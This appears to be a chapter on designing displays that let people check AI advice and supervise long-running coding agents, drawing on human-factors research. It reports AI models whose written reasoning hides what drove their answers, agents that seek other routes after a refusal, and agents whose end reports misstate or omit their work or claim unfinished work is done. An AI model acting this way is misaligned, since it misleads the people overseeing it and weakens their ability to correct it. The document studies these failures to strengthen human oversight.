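A rationale helps users catch errors if they can check it against something other than the agent's own account. The main kinds of rationale differ a good deal in how well they allow this.

| Kind of rationale | Example for DURESS | What the operator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | "Falling level 60%, low inflow 30%, demand 10%" | The readings, but not whether the weights make sense |
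| Similar examples | "This action worked in 9 of 12 earlier cases" | Whether the earlier cases were really similar, if the display links to them |
| Contrast with a rejected option | "Stream A cannot supply more because its pump is at its limit" | The constraint that rules out the other option |
| Cited evidence | The two flow readings, with their times and sensors | Whether the source exists, is current and supports the claim |
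| Free text | A paragraph on why stream B is the better choice | Only the statements that refer to something the operator can look up |

Feature weights estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. Developers can use them to detect when a model relies on something irrelevant. Hattab (2026) points out in *Human Agency, Causality, and the Human Computer Interface in High-Stakes Artificial Intelligence* that feature weights show correlations, but people who ask "why?" usually want a cause. A doctor can't tell from a high weight for fever in a diagnostic model whether the fever caused the illness or both came from something else.

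*A Cognitive Engineering Approach to Transparency of Contrastivity of AI Algorithms* (Obolonkova, 2025) places such weights in an ecological display. The thesis uses a language model that predicts people's occupations from text, and links the weights of single words to higher-level purposes such as fairness. It also calculates how well each explanation separates the chosen occupation from the alternatives. This could help an auditor look for patterns of bias, but a high contrast score does not mean the prediction is right.

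When an AI supports a recommendation with past cases, the choice of cases affects how strong the support looks. The display should include the failures and show how today's case differs from the earlier ones. Suppose an action succeeded in nine of 12 cases, and all three failures happened while pump A was blocked. If pump A is blocked now, those failures are more relevant than the overall success rate.

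An explanation of why the agent chose one option over another is often the easiest rationale to check, because it includes a constraint. People also tend to ask why the agent didn't choose the option they had in mind. The agent may compare its choice with a weak alternative, so users need a way to enter their own.

Citations let the user check the source, but a genuine citation may not support the claim, and the agent may have left out contrary evidence. If two sensors disagree about the flow in stream B, the display should show both readings, even if the agent used only one.

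### Why explanations can increase overreliance

Explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it is correct, even though they are meant to help people tell good advice from bad. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found this effect in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found it with a language model in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

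There are several likely reasons. Checking an explanation takes effort, and people may assume the agent is competent just because it gives one. An explanation usually supports one answer, which makes others harder to think of. It may also repeat the agent's mistake in a more convincing form.

One remedy is to ask for the person's own judgement first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to choose ways to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. People relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it. They liked these designs less than ordinary explanations. People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than others.

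Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's can lead them to reject correct advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists and found that those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The method also takes time, and it goes against the MAHALO project's advice to give air traffic controllers a recommendation before they have made up their minds. It probably suits medical diagnosis better than urgent air traffic conflicts.

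Another remedy is to show the evidence for and against each option. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared this with giving a recommendation. With the evidence, people made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI, but they also rejected slightly more good advice. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), people checked factual claims. Explanations that argued both sides reduced overreliance, but people were no more accurate with them than with a search engine. If the same model writes both sides, both may contain the same false information.

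Making AI answers easier to check has better support. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. When a maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check, people accepted fewer wrong answers. When checking the explanation took about as much work as solving the maze, the benefit disappeared. Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the language model gave sources.

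In a maze, anyone can see whether a path crosses a wall. The solution space diagram allows a similar check for aircraft, and the mass balance allows one for DURESS. Where no such check exists, as with a prediction about how a patient will respond to a drug, a longer explanation will not provide one, so the designer may do better to show how often such predictions have been right.

### Ways of showing uncertainty

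The right form depends on what is uncertain and what the operator can do about it.

A **calibrated probability** suits a yes-or-no outcome, for example "80% likely to keep reservoir 1 above its minimum". Calibrated means that, over many cases marked 80%, about 80% turn out as predicted. The number is compact and easy to compare, but people may not know which event it refers to. "80% confident" could refer to the sensor reading, the diagnosis or the success of the action.

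A **frequency**, such as "the level stayed above its minimum in 40 of 50 similar cases", makes the comparison explicit. It also shows how many cases the figure is based on, which matters because 4 out of 5 is much weaker evidence than 40 out of 50. The designer has to define what counts as similar.

A **range** suits a quantity, for example "volume in five minutes: 0.35 to 0.45 cubic metres". Operators can see at once whether the uncertainty matters if the range is drawn beside the minimum level. The label must state how often the true value should fall inside the range, because a 50% range and a 95% range can look identical.

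A **warning of an unfamiliar case** alerts the operator that the agent has little relevant experience, for example because the two pumps have never run at reduced power together. A probability can mislead here because it is based on cases unlike this one. Hattab recommends turning raw scores into statements that suggest an action, such as "Low confidence, input is novel". Hattab also distinguishes uncertainty due to the model's limited knowledge from uncertainty due to noisy data. This helps control room operators decide whether to take a second reading from a noisy sensor or pay closer attention to an unfamiliar situation.

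Showing an AI's confidence does not guarantee better decisions. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the aid labelled its advice "somewhat" or "highly" confident, but this did not make people use the advice more accurately. The two vague labels may have given people too little information, so the result does not rule out a benefit from more specific ones. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* cites several experiments in which information about uncertainty improved performance. In one, by Helldin and colleagues, people with uncertainty information classified targets more accurately but took longer and reported more workload.

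### A calibration check

Before putting a probability on the display, the designer should compare the agent's stated confidence with how often its recommendations were correct. For example, a team might test 200 recommendations in a simulator, where it can check whether each one was correct.

| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Correct | Observed accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 31 | 62% | 2 points |
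| 80% | 50 | 38 | 76% | 4 points |
| 95% | 100 | 83 | 83% | 12 points |

To get the average gap, weight each gap by its number of recommendations:

(50 × 2 + 50 × 4 + 100 × 12) / 200 = 7.5 percentage points

The agent is overconfident in the cases where an operator is least likely to check, and the average doesn't show this. The first two gaps are small enough to be chance. But at 95% confidence, 100 recommendations should include about 5 errors, and these included 17. Chance would typically move that count by only about 2.

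Before changing the label from 95% to 83%, the team should look at which recommendations failed. Suppose 80 of the 100 recommendations involved familiar plant conditions, and 74 of those were correct (about 93%). The other 20 involved unfamiliar conditions, and only 9 were correct (45%). A label of 83% would then be wrong for both groups. The team would do better to keep the high figure for familiar conditions and show a warning instead for unfamiliar ones. It should confirm the split on new cases, because it found the pattern after seeing the results.

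Confidence scores have to be well calibrated and also separate good recommendations from bad ones. The agent was right in 152 of the 200 cases, so it could label every recommendation "76%" and be perfectly calibrated on average, but that label would not help an operator decide which recommendations to check.

Records from real operations can also mislead the team, because nobody learns whether a rejected recommendation would have worked. The records show outcomes only for recommendations that looked acceptable to operators, which may make the agent seem more reliable than it is. The team needs to repeat the check after any change to the model, its data or the plant.

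### Written reasoning from language models

A language model can produce several paragraphs of reasoning before or after its answer. This text may not be faithful, meaning it may not reflect what actually produced the answer. Designers may still be tempted to display it as the rationale because it is fluent and looks like a record of how the model reached the answer.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that a model's explanation can omit what influenced its answer. They gave models sample questions in which the correct choice was always "A". This pushed the models towards "A" on new questions, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern and gave plausible arguments for the answer.

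*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested models trained to reason at length by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so longer reasoning should not be taken as a sign of honesty.

Those models are now old, but the problem persists in newer ones. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. A short, tidy rationale may therefore leave out most of what produced the answer.

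Written reasoning can still give an operator a reason to doubt a recommendation, for example if the text describes valve B1 as open when the valve sensor shows it is closed. Finding no mistake is much weaker evidence that the recommendation is right, because the text may omit the step that went wrong. The institute also says that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning for monitoring, so developers and investigators should keep it even if operators do not see it by default.

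For an operator, whether the agent's stated reason is true often matters more than whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the agent actually decided. Suppose the agent chose stream B because of an old shift note in its favour, but wrote that stream B had 4 litres a second to spare. The explanation is unfaithful, but the operator can check the spare capacity on the plant display, and if it is real, the recommendation may still be sound. Faithfulness matters more for predicting what the agent will do next time, because the note could lead it to choose stream B again even if the stream has no spare capacity.

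The display should therefore give the operator claims to check, in place of a narrative to believe. For the DURESS recommendation, it could show:

- the proposed change, marked on the flow scale for stream B
- the readings the agent received, with their times and any sensors that disagree
- the mass balance before and after the change, calculated by a separate program from the plant's own sensors
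- the predicted level as a range, drawn next to the minimum
- the condition that would make the recommendation wrong, such as a rise in demand of more than 1 litre a second

Most of these items come from the plant or from ordinary calculation, so they do not depend on the accuracy of the model's description of itself. The predicted range may come from the model, but the operator can compare it with the actual level as the water comes in. If the level is still falling after 20 seconds, the prediction was wrong, and the operator should check the reservoir and its sensors before accepting another recommendation based on the same readings.

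## Supervising an AI agent that works through long tasks

An operator who receives a recommendation has one decision to check, but an AI agent that spends six hours changing a program takes hundreds of small actions, many while nobody is watching. The person who set the task may come back to find it finished as intended, finished in a way they didn't want, or stuck.

Suppose a theatre asks an agent to speed up seat selection on its booking website, and customers keep buying tickets while the agent works. A developer supervises the agent but also has other work to do.

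### Observing, predicting and directing the agent

Robot designers met this problem before software developers did. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, describe a method for designing machines that work alongside people. It rests on three needs:

- Observability: each side can see the relevant parts of the other's status, and what the other knows about the task and its surroundings.
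- Predictability: each side acts regularly enough that the other can count on it when planning.
- Directability: each side can influence the other, through commands, suggestions or a timely warning.

All three needs run in both directions. For example, the agent has to notice when the developer edits a file it is using.

Johnson and colleagues advise designers to provide enough of each, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little. Designers work out how much is enough by listing the subtasks and asking who can do each one, how reliably, and who could help. The booking agent can write code by itself, so the developer need not follow every line. It judges less reliably whether the tests resemble what customers do, so the developer needs to see what the tests cover. Somebody has to tell it that tickets for the Christmas show go on sale at noon tomorrow, so the display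 needs a place to enter such limits.

Team IHMC used the method to design its operator interface for the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) cites an analysis linking the method to the team's success. But the competition was not a controlled comparison, and operators did not leave their robots alone for hours.

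### What the display has to contain

The three needs lead to a short list of contents. The last column matters because an agent can describe its own work wrongly.

| On the display | Mainly helps to | For the booking service | Best source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal as the agent understands it | Observe, direct | "Show free seats in under a second. Leave payment alone." | The agent, with the developer's corrections |
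| Plan | Predict, direct | Five steps, ending with the release to customers | The agent, with the developer's edits |
| Current step | Observe | Step 3, moving seat holds, 14 minutes so far | The record of actions |
| Changes made | Observe | Four files and one setting; nothing live yet | The system that stores versions of the code |
| Evidence | Observe | 212 tests passed on the current version | The test system |
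| Open doubts | Predict, direct | "I assumed that a hold lasts ten minutes." | The agent |
| What the developer can undo | Direct | The code, at any time; bookings made after the release, no | The backup and release systems |

Some interfaces already let people edit the agent's plan. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system for an agent that uses a web browser, lets people change the plan before the agent starts, take over the browser, and approve actions that are hard to reverse. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology company use Magentic-UI. Several changed their goal after seeing part of the result, so editing the plan only at the start would not have been enough for them. Some also wanted the display to mark how a revised plan differed from the old one.

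Editing a plan also does not ensure that users judge the result well. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite research in which involving users in planning did not produce appropriate trust. For example, a person can approve a sensible five-step plan and still miss that the agent carried out the third step badly.

### The service beneath the task

The list so far describes the agent's work. The developer also needs to see how that work affects the booking service, which calls for an abstraction hierarchy.

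| Level | In the booking service |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Customers can book the seats they want, and the theatre receives the money |
| Limits that must hold | Sold, held and free seats add up to 500; every ticket has one payment; the database accepts at most 100 connections at once |
| Functions | Showing free seats, holding a seat during payment, taking payment, issuing tickets |
| Components | Website, database, cache (a fast temporary store), link to the payment company |
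| Files and settings | The seat-hold code, the table of bookings, the ten-minute limit on holds |

Each step of the agent's plan can link to the parts of the hierarchy it touches, although the plan itself is not part of the hierarchy. Step 3 changes the seat-hold code, which runs in the cache and the database. These hold seats during payment, so a mistake there could upset the seat balance. Before the agent takes a step, the developer can follow its links upwards to see which limits the step could break.

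The seat balance works like the mass balance in DURESS. Before the change, 320 of the hall's 500 seats are sold, 30 are on hold and 150 are free. The agent moves the holds from the database to the cache. When a customer gives up and the hold expires, the cache deletes it, but nothing puts the seat back on the free list. An hour after the release, 350 seats are sold, 25 are on hold and 113 are free. These add up to 488, so 12 seats can no longer be sold. The balance reveals this bug even if nobody foresaw it, while the website is faster and all 212 tests pass because none of them waits ten minutes for a hold to expire.

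The limit on connections can warn of trouble ahead:

connections in use = requests per second × seconds for which each request keeps a connection

Suppose the agent's change makes each request keep its connection for 0.6 seconds. On a quiet morning with 50 requests a second, the service uses 30 connections, under the limit of 100. When the Christmas tickets go on sale and the rate reaches 200 requests a second, it would need 120. A display that calculates the number of connections needed for the expected traffic lets the developer stop the release the day before the sale.

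### From a log to a screen

Many agent interfaces list actions in the order they happened. For the booking service, the entries might be "read seat-hold code", "edited seat-hold code", "ran tests, 212 passed", "changed cache setting", and "released version 48". Each entry is correct, as each meter in an old control room was. But to discover the missing seats, the developer would have to know where the holds are now stored, remember what happens when one expires, and notice that no test covers expiry.

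A log line can also go out of date. If the agent edits the code again after running the tests, "212 passed" refers to the earlier version. The display should label each result with the code version tested, and clear the result when the code changes.

Agent logs are also long. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that one user task generates about 12 actions and 3,200 words. At the average reading speed the paper gives, 238 words a minute, reading the log for one task takes about 13 minutes.

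In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people found the record of the agent's steps and reasons, called the trace, wordy and repetitive. One task was to calculate what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of the people noticed.

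A better screen for the booking service would show the purpose, the goal as the agent understands it, and the agent's assumptions at the top. Below these, a frame of fixed length would represent the 500 seats, with a bar inside it coloured to show how many are sold, held and free. Missing seats would leave a gap at the end of the bar, and seats sold twice would push it past the frame. Next to it, a vertical bar would show the connections in use, with a line at 100 and a second mark at tomorrow's expected peak.

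The middle of the screen would show the components, with solid outlines around those the agent has changed and dashed outlines around those it plans to change. The plan would run along the bottom. Selecting a step would highlight the components it touches, the limits that depend on them and the evidence so far. Steps the agent has dropped would stay visible, crossed out. A separate area would hold questions for the developer and a list of changes that can still be undone, and for how long. The full log would be one click away.

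A program that the agent cannot change should count the seats. The counts will disagree briefly whenever a booking is in progress, so the display should emphasise a difference only if it lasts.

This screen is untested. Existing studies mostly measure how well people can retrieve information. In a test of *AgentGUI* (2026), an interface for observing and steering long-running agents, eight people answered questions about agent traces with it and with an existing dashboard. This fairly tests how well people look things up, but a supervisor often doesn't know which question to ask.

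### Which actions need approval

An agent that asked before every action would save the developer little work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) provides data that can help designers decide when an agent should ask. It analysed 5,851 coding sessions by real developers, of which 5,475 had recorded actions. Of the 355,942 actions in those sessions, only 1,148, or 0.3%, matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. Asking only before these actions would produce about one request every five sessions, compared with an average of 65 requests per session if the agent asked before every action.

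The true share of risky actions must be higher, because the pattern covers only a few kinds of command. It leaves out other actions that can't be undone, such as emailing customers or reading a password. But the gap between 65 requests and one every five sessions is wide enough to add these and still have far fewer than 65.

| Action in the booking service | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading code, running tests on a copy | Proceed | Nothing outside the copy changes |
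| Editing code that is not yet live | Proceed and show the changes | The developer can discard them |
| Releasing a new version to customers | Ask | The old version can return, but wrong bookings remain |
| Deleting a column from the bookings table | Ask, once someone has tested the backup | Recovery may take hours |
| Opening stored card details | Never | The task does not need them |

The team should set these rules. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much freedom they gave their agents, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained 2%. An agent's permissions may therefore depend more on who started it than on what it is doing.

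### Why people stop reading the requests

In the same survey, 64% of developers said that they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share varied by type of action, from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were almost as likely as the others to often approve some type of action this way (61% against 67%), and chance could explain the difference.

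Developers who knew of problems with agents didn't review more closely either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavier users may hear of more problems and also approve more without close review, but the difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The answers are self-reported, and quickly approving a familiar, harmless action can be reasonable.

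Records of actual behaviour support this. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared each reviewer's early and late decisions on pull requests (proposed code changes) that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers put less effort into comments. Approval of pull requests submitted by humans fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload explains the results better than improvement in the agents does, partly because the wait for review also grew.

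Poorly designed approval requests make an agent harder to supervise. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

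Some tools might try to learn a user's preferences from past approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline. Even many approvals are therefore weak evidence that the user wants the next request to go through without review.

### What a request has to show

"Run migrate.sh? Allow / Always allow / Deny" gives the developer a file name to judge. A useful request for the same action would show:

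- the effect: the 30 current seat holds move to the cache, and the bookings table stays as it is
- the reason: step 3 of the plan, which the developer agreed to this morning
- the limits at risk: the seat balance
- the evidence: the move worked on a copy of yesterday's data, but nobody has tested what happens when a hold expires
- the way back: restoring the old holds takes two minutes and loses any made since
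- the scope of a yes: this action, once

The effect shown should come from a trial run on a copy wherever possible, because the agent's own description may repeat its mistake. The line about the untested expiry is the most useful here because it gives the developer a reason to delay approval.

The developer also needs to be able to give answers other than yes or no. Four participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to propose an alternative when the agent called them back. In the booking service, the developer could reply "do this after midnight" or "test an expired hold first". If the developer says no, the display should show the agent's next action beside the refusal, because agents tend to look for another way to finish the task.

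*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether an action is recoverable, and Wu and colleagues recommend previewing what it will change. In their survey, developers who inspected differences between code versions were less likely to approve four types of sensitive action without close review. They suggest that having something concrete to check may help, but present the idea that previews improve decisions as a hypothesis for others to test. A detailed preview might also make people feel more confident without making them more careful.

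### When to interrupt

Permission requests catch only some problems, because an agent can build the wrong thing while staying within its permissions. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in, 65% cited a misunderstood task or wrong direction, 54% a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% changes beyond the request. Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command.

Having the agent state the goal and what it will leave alone before it starts helps catch misunderstandings when they waste the least work. Once work was under way, developers most often wanted the agent to pause before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code (65%) and when instructions were ambiguous (57%). Developers who had stepped in because an agent took too long or cost too much were more likely to want a pause when time or cost exceeded expectations.

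For ordinary doubts, a rough rule compares the two costs. The agent should ask if

chance of being wrong × time lost if wrong > time the interruption costs

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent has misread how long a hold should last. If that would waste an hour of work, the expected loss is 12 minutes, which justifies a five-minute interruption. If the agent could redo the work in ten minutes, the expected loss is two minutes, so it should continue and list the assumption. The rule depends on a decent estimate of the chance of error, which the agent may not have. It also doesn't apply when a mistake could cause harm that nobody can undo, and in those cases the agent should always ask.

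The agent should group questions that can wait, as two participants in the Magentic-UI study requested. Interruptions also seem to affect the quality of review. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were more likely to say that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand. The correlation was weak (0.22), and the survey cannot show which caused which.

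### Handing the work back

When the agent finishes, the developer usually reads a summary that the agent wrote. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared these summaries with the stated plan and with the log recorded by the surrounding software. On average, a summary mentioned about one action in 11.

A summary need not mention every file the agent opened. It is more worrying that reports covered no more of the work in sessions that later needed human correction than in other sessions. The further the agent's actions departed from its plan, the more the report tended to resemble the plan. The sessions that strayed furthest from the plan may therefore look the most orderly to a developer who reads only the report.

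The simplest remedy is to show the agent's plan, log and report side by side. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measure departure from the plan as the share of planned steps that do not appear in the log in the planned order. If the agent planned to edit, test, review and release, but the log contains only edit, test and release, the departure is one in four, and the display can mark the missing review. The measure compares only broad types of action, so it would not detect that the agent tested the wrong file.

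Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried several other formats for finished work. In their second study, 12 people judged answers using a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with citations, or a specification listing the requirements and the agent's assumptions. They recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. The comparison is rough because each format had different tasks. People who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable.

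The third study had 12 new participants look for errors using an improved specification linked to the trace, or the ordinary trace alone. They found errors faster with the specification, averaging 230 seconds rather than 271. But overall accuracy barely changed (77% with the specification, 73% without), and participants who missed an error were more confident in their wrong answer when they had the specification (4.8 on a seven-point scale, against 3.6). Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside the requirements caused this overconfidence. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand from the agent's own account, so requirements that the agent wrongly reported as met also got ticks.

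The display should therefore show a tick only when a test or a count supports it, and the agent's own claims should look different. Participants particularly liked seeing the agent's assumptions and what it had failed to find. When the agent hands work on the booking service back to the developer, it should also state what is live, what is still running, and what will happen if the developer does nothing, such as a backup expiring on Friday.

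### More work than people can review

Agents can produce work faster than people can review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check.

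| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have given the same total attention as their workload grew.

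Code quality did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes were no more likely to lead to a quick bug fix. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that these measures miss outages and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The data also come from a single company with an unlimited budget for AI tools. Much of the earlier review may have been unnecessary.

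An interface can help a limited number of reviewers choose what to check first. Sorting changes by the limits they could break would put a two-line change to seat holds ahead of a thousand-line change to the help pages. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports interviews with 24 developers who had heavy review loads, some of whom used AI review to decide where to look. As with other automatic highlighting, people may then search less in the parts the AI hasn't marked.

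### Many agents on one screen

Developers increasingly run several agents at once. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced users at Microsoft, most of whom ran two to four sessions at a time. They lost track of which window belonged to which task, and overlooked agents that had stalled or were waiting for an answer.

ParallelPilot, the tool built from these interviews, has a planning page that shows which tasks depend on one another, a recorder that keeps each agent's history, and a dashboard that shows which agents need attention. Sixteen developers completed short coding tasks with and without it. They finished 63% more tasks per unit of time with the tool, ran one more agent at their busiest moment and spent less effort keeping track. Fourteen preferred it to their usual setup. However, the developers did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an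 agent. A developer who knows that an agent needs help still has to get back to the code and work out what is wrong.

*Exploring Effects of Information Filtering With a VR Interface for Multi-Robot Supervision* (Butters, Jonasson and Pawar, 2021) tested filters that hide information, which could help fit more agents on the screen. In the study, 26 people directed nine simulated robots in virtual reality. They disliked a filter that hid details of distant robots, and a filter by type of information made no significant difference. The researchers acknowledge that the tasks may have been too easy to need a filter. Their division of information into facts about one robot, several robots and the whole area is still useful for supervising AI agents.

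An average can easily hide a single failure. If 39 of 40 agents are fine, a summary could read "98% on track" while the fortieth is deleting bookings. The overall status should therefore match that of the worst agent. Each agent also needs a fixed place on the screen, for the same reason each plant did in the earlier control room.

An agent that has gone wrong may show no sign of it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said they often saw agents claim to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. A dashboard that sorts by requests for help would put such an agent last. Each agent's tile should therefore show how long ago an independent check last confirmed its work, and the supervisor should inspect a few agents at random from those that haven't asked for help.

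Some faults come from how the work of several agents fits together. *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one agent that changes an interface between two programs while another keeps building on the old version. Both can report good progress. In the paper's experiments, a single agent had the highest share of its code changes accepted, 86%, but only 8% of the requirements worked in full in the shared product, the lowest share. A team of agents with enforced working rules had 81% of its changes accepted and completed 20% of the requirements. An overview of the booking service should therefore show the seat balance and the other shared limits most prominently, with the agents' own progress below.

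Human review already seems limited among people who run many agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Another person reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, but under 30% of pull requests from people running fleets of agents. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before they used agents, so some of the gap comes from who they are and what they work on.

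### How far the ecological approach carries over

Researchers have proposed ecological interface design for generative AI at least twice. *Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) compares today's AI tools with earlier automation in aircraft and factories. In both, people moved from doing the work to checking it, and lost situation awareness. For instance, programmers debugging AI-written code could no longer rely on their sense of where the bug might be. Ecological interface design is one of five remedies the paper suggests.

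*From Task to Intentionality Automation* (Simões-Marques, 2026) proposes replacing the "processing" bar with a live map of the agent's work on four levels: the person's intent, the agent's planning, its tools, and its data and code. At checkpoints, the agent would show the subgoals it has inferred, and a person would confirm them before it continued.

The checkpoints fit the survey evidence well, since misunderstood tasks are the most common reason for stepping in. The map is more doubtful because it describes the agent's activity, whereas work domain analysis describes what the agent is working on. In the booking example, a map of the agent's plan would show "move holds to cache: done" under "make seat selection faster" and would look consistent. The missing seats would appear only on a map of the service.

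Such a map is possible only when enough is known about the task's constraints. Many constraints are well known in software, including capacities, permissions, dependencies between files, and balances such as seats or money. Far fewer are known for research or writing. A report must cite real sources and its sums must add up, but no equation relates its contents to what the reader needed to know. The person's wishes may also change halfway through. The language model's internal workings give a designer nothing to draw that is comparable to the conservation of mass.

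Showing only the constraints that are easy to check can lead people to overlook other errors. In the third Magentic-UI study, people often checked the arithmetic, where right and wrong were clear, and missed an error elsewhere. Similarly, a prominent seat balance could reassure a developer whose agent had just set every ticket price to zero. To reveal that error, the display would need to show payments beside the seat balance, and the designer would have to anticipate that need.

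Both proposals are arguments supported by research on other systems. The Magentic-UI and ParallelPilot experiments each tested related ideas with about a dozen people, but their displays were based on studies of users and their difficulties, not on an analysis of the constraints in the work. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether an ecological display would help someone catch an agent's mistake.

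The effort of the analysis is also harder to justify when an agent's work keeps changing. A power plant stays much the same for decades, while an agent may work on a booking service in the morning and a tax form in the afternoon. A company whose agents change the same service every day can reuse one model of that service, and could start with two or three balances that a program can already count. For a one-off task, a list of requirements, assumptions and things the agent could not find takes much less work to produce than a model.

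## Testing whether people can use the display and catch the AI's errors

The experiments described so far tested other people's displays, often with small groups. A team about to install its own display has to test it with its own operators and its own AI. Nuclear regulators have worked out a detailed way to do this. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711) describes what the commission's staff look for when they review a control room design. Its third revision dates from 2012, before today's AI advisers, but much of the procedure still applies.

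### Checking the content first

The team should check the display against the task analysis before simulator tests begin. In the NRC's procedure, the plant's designers list every display and control, then compare the list with the operator needs identified in the task analysis. They record a discrepancy if an item is missing, if it lacks the necessary range or precision, or if no task requires it.

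The last rule can cause problems for an ecological display, because operators may need the mass balance in DURESS even if no procedure mentions it. The guidance partly allows for this, since it warns that an item may seem unnecessary only because the task analysis overlooked the need for it. A sensible solution is to check each item against both the task analysis and the work domain analysis, and to remove it only if neither shows a need for it.

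If the display carries AI advice, the team should also list the sensors that each displayed value and each recommendation depend on, to find where one faulty sensor could make both wrong. Doing this on paper costs much less than running six crews through a simulator.

### Choosing the scenarios

The scenarios should cover routine plant operation, a fault that has a procedure, and a fault that nobody prepared for.

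The third kind is awkward to produce because somebody has to think of it. But it only has to be new to the operators and the display's designers, so outsiders can write it and keep it secret until the design is final. The NRC already requires that nobody on the validation team has worked on the design.

Such a scenario can combine two known faults. The NRC's example is a broken tube in a steam generator, which lets radioactive water from the reactor loop into the steam side of the plant. Operators normally recognise this by the radiation. If the radiation monitors on that side have also failed, the only remaining signs are slight changes in pressure and water level, which could have other causes. Procedures may still help the crew treat the symptoms, but the crew has to understand the plant to find the cause.

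The quality of the AI's advice should vary too.

| Advice | Example in DURESS | How the operator could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Demand on reservoir 1 rises by 3 litres a second, and the AI recommends taking 3 more from stream B | Stream B has 4 to spare, and the mass balance comes out even |
| Plainly wrong | The AI recommends the same thing while pump B is off | The label on the pump |
| Wrong but plausible | The sensor on the branch from stream A to reservoir 1 reads 2 litres a second too high, so the AI infers a leak and recommends draining the reservoir for repair | The two branch flows in stream A add up to more than the main flow, as in the earlier example of this fault |

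The team should test as many combinations of plant condition and advice type as time allows. If the AI is wrong only during unusual faults, participants can learn to reject its advice whenever the plant looks unusual, and they will appear to be skilled at catching its errors. The test therefore needs some plausible but wrong advice during normal operation and some good advice during unusual faults.

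Errors the AI has made in trials are better test material than invented ones, which may be easier to spot. The team should replay recorded advice, because a language model that writes a new answer each time would give every participant a different test. Wrong advice should also seem fairly rare. In the experiment on misreported aircraft positions described earlier, researchers mixed in runs without any advice and rotated the map by 180 degrees so that participants would not recognise repeated traffic patterns.

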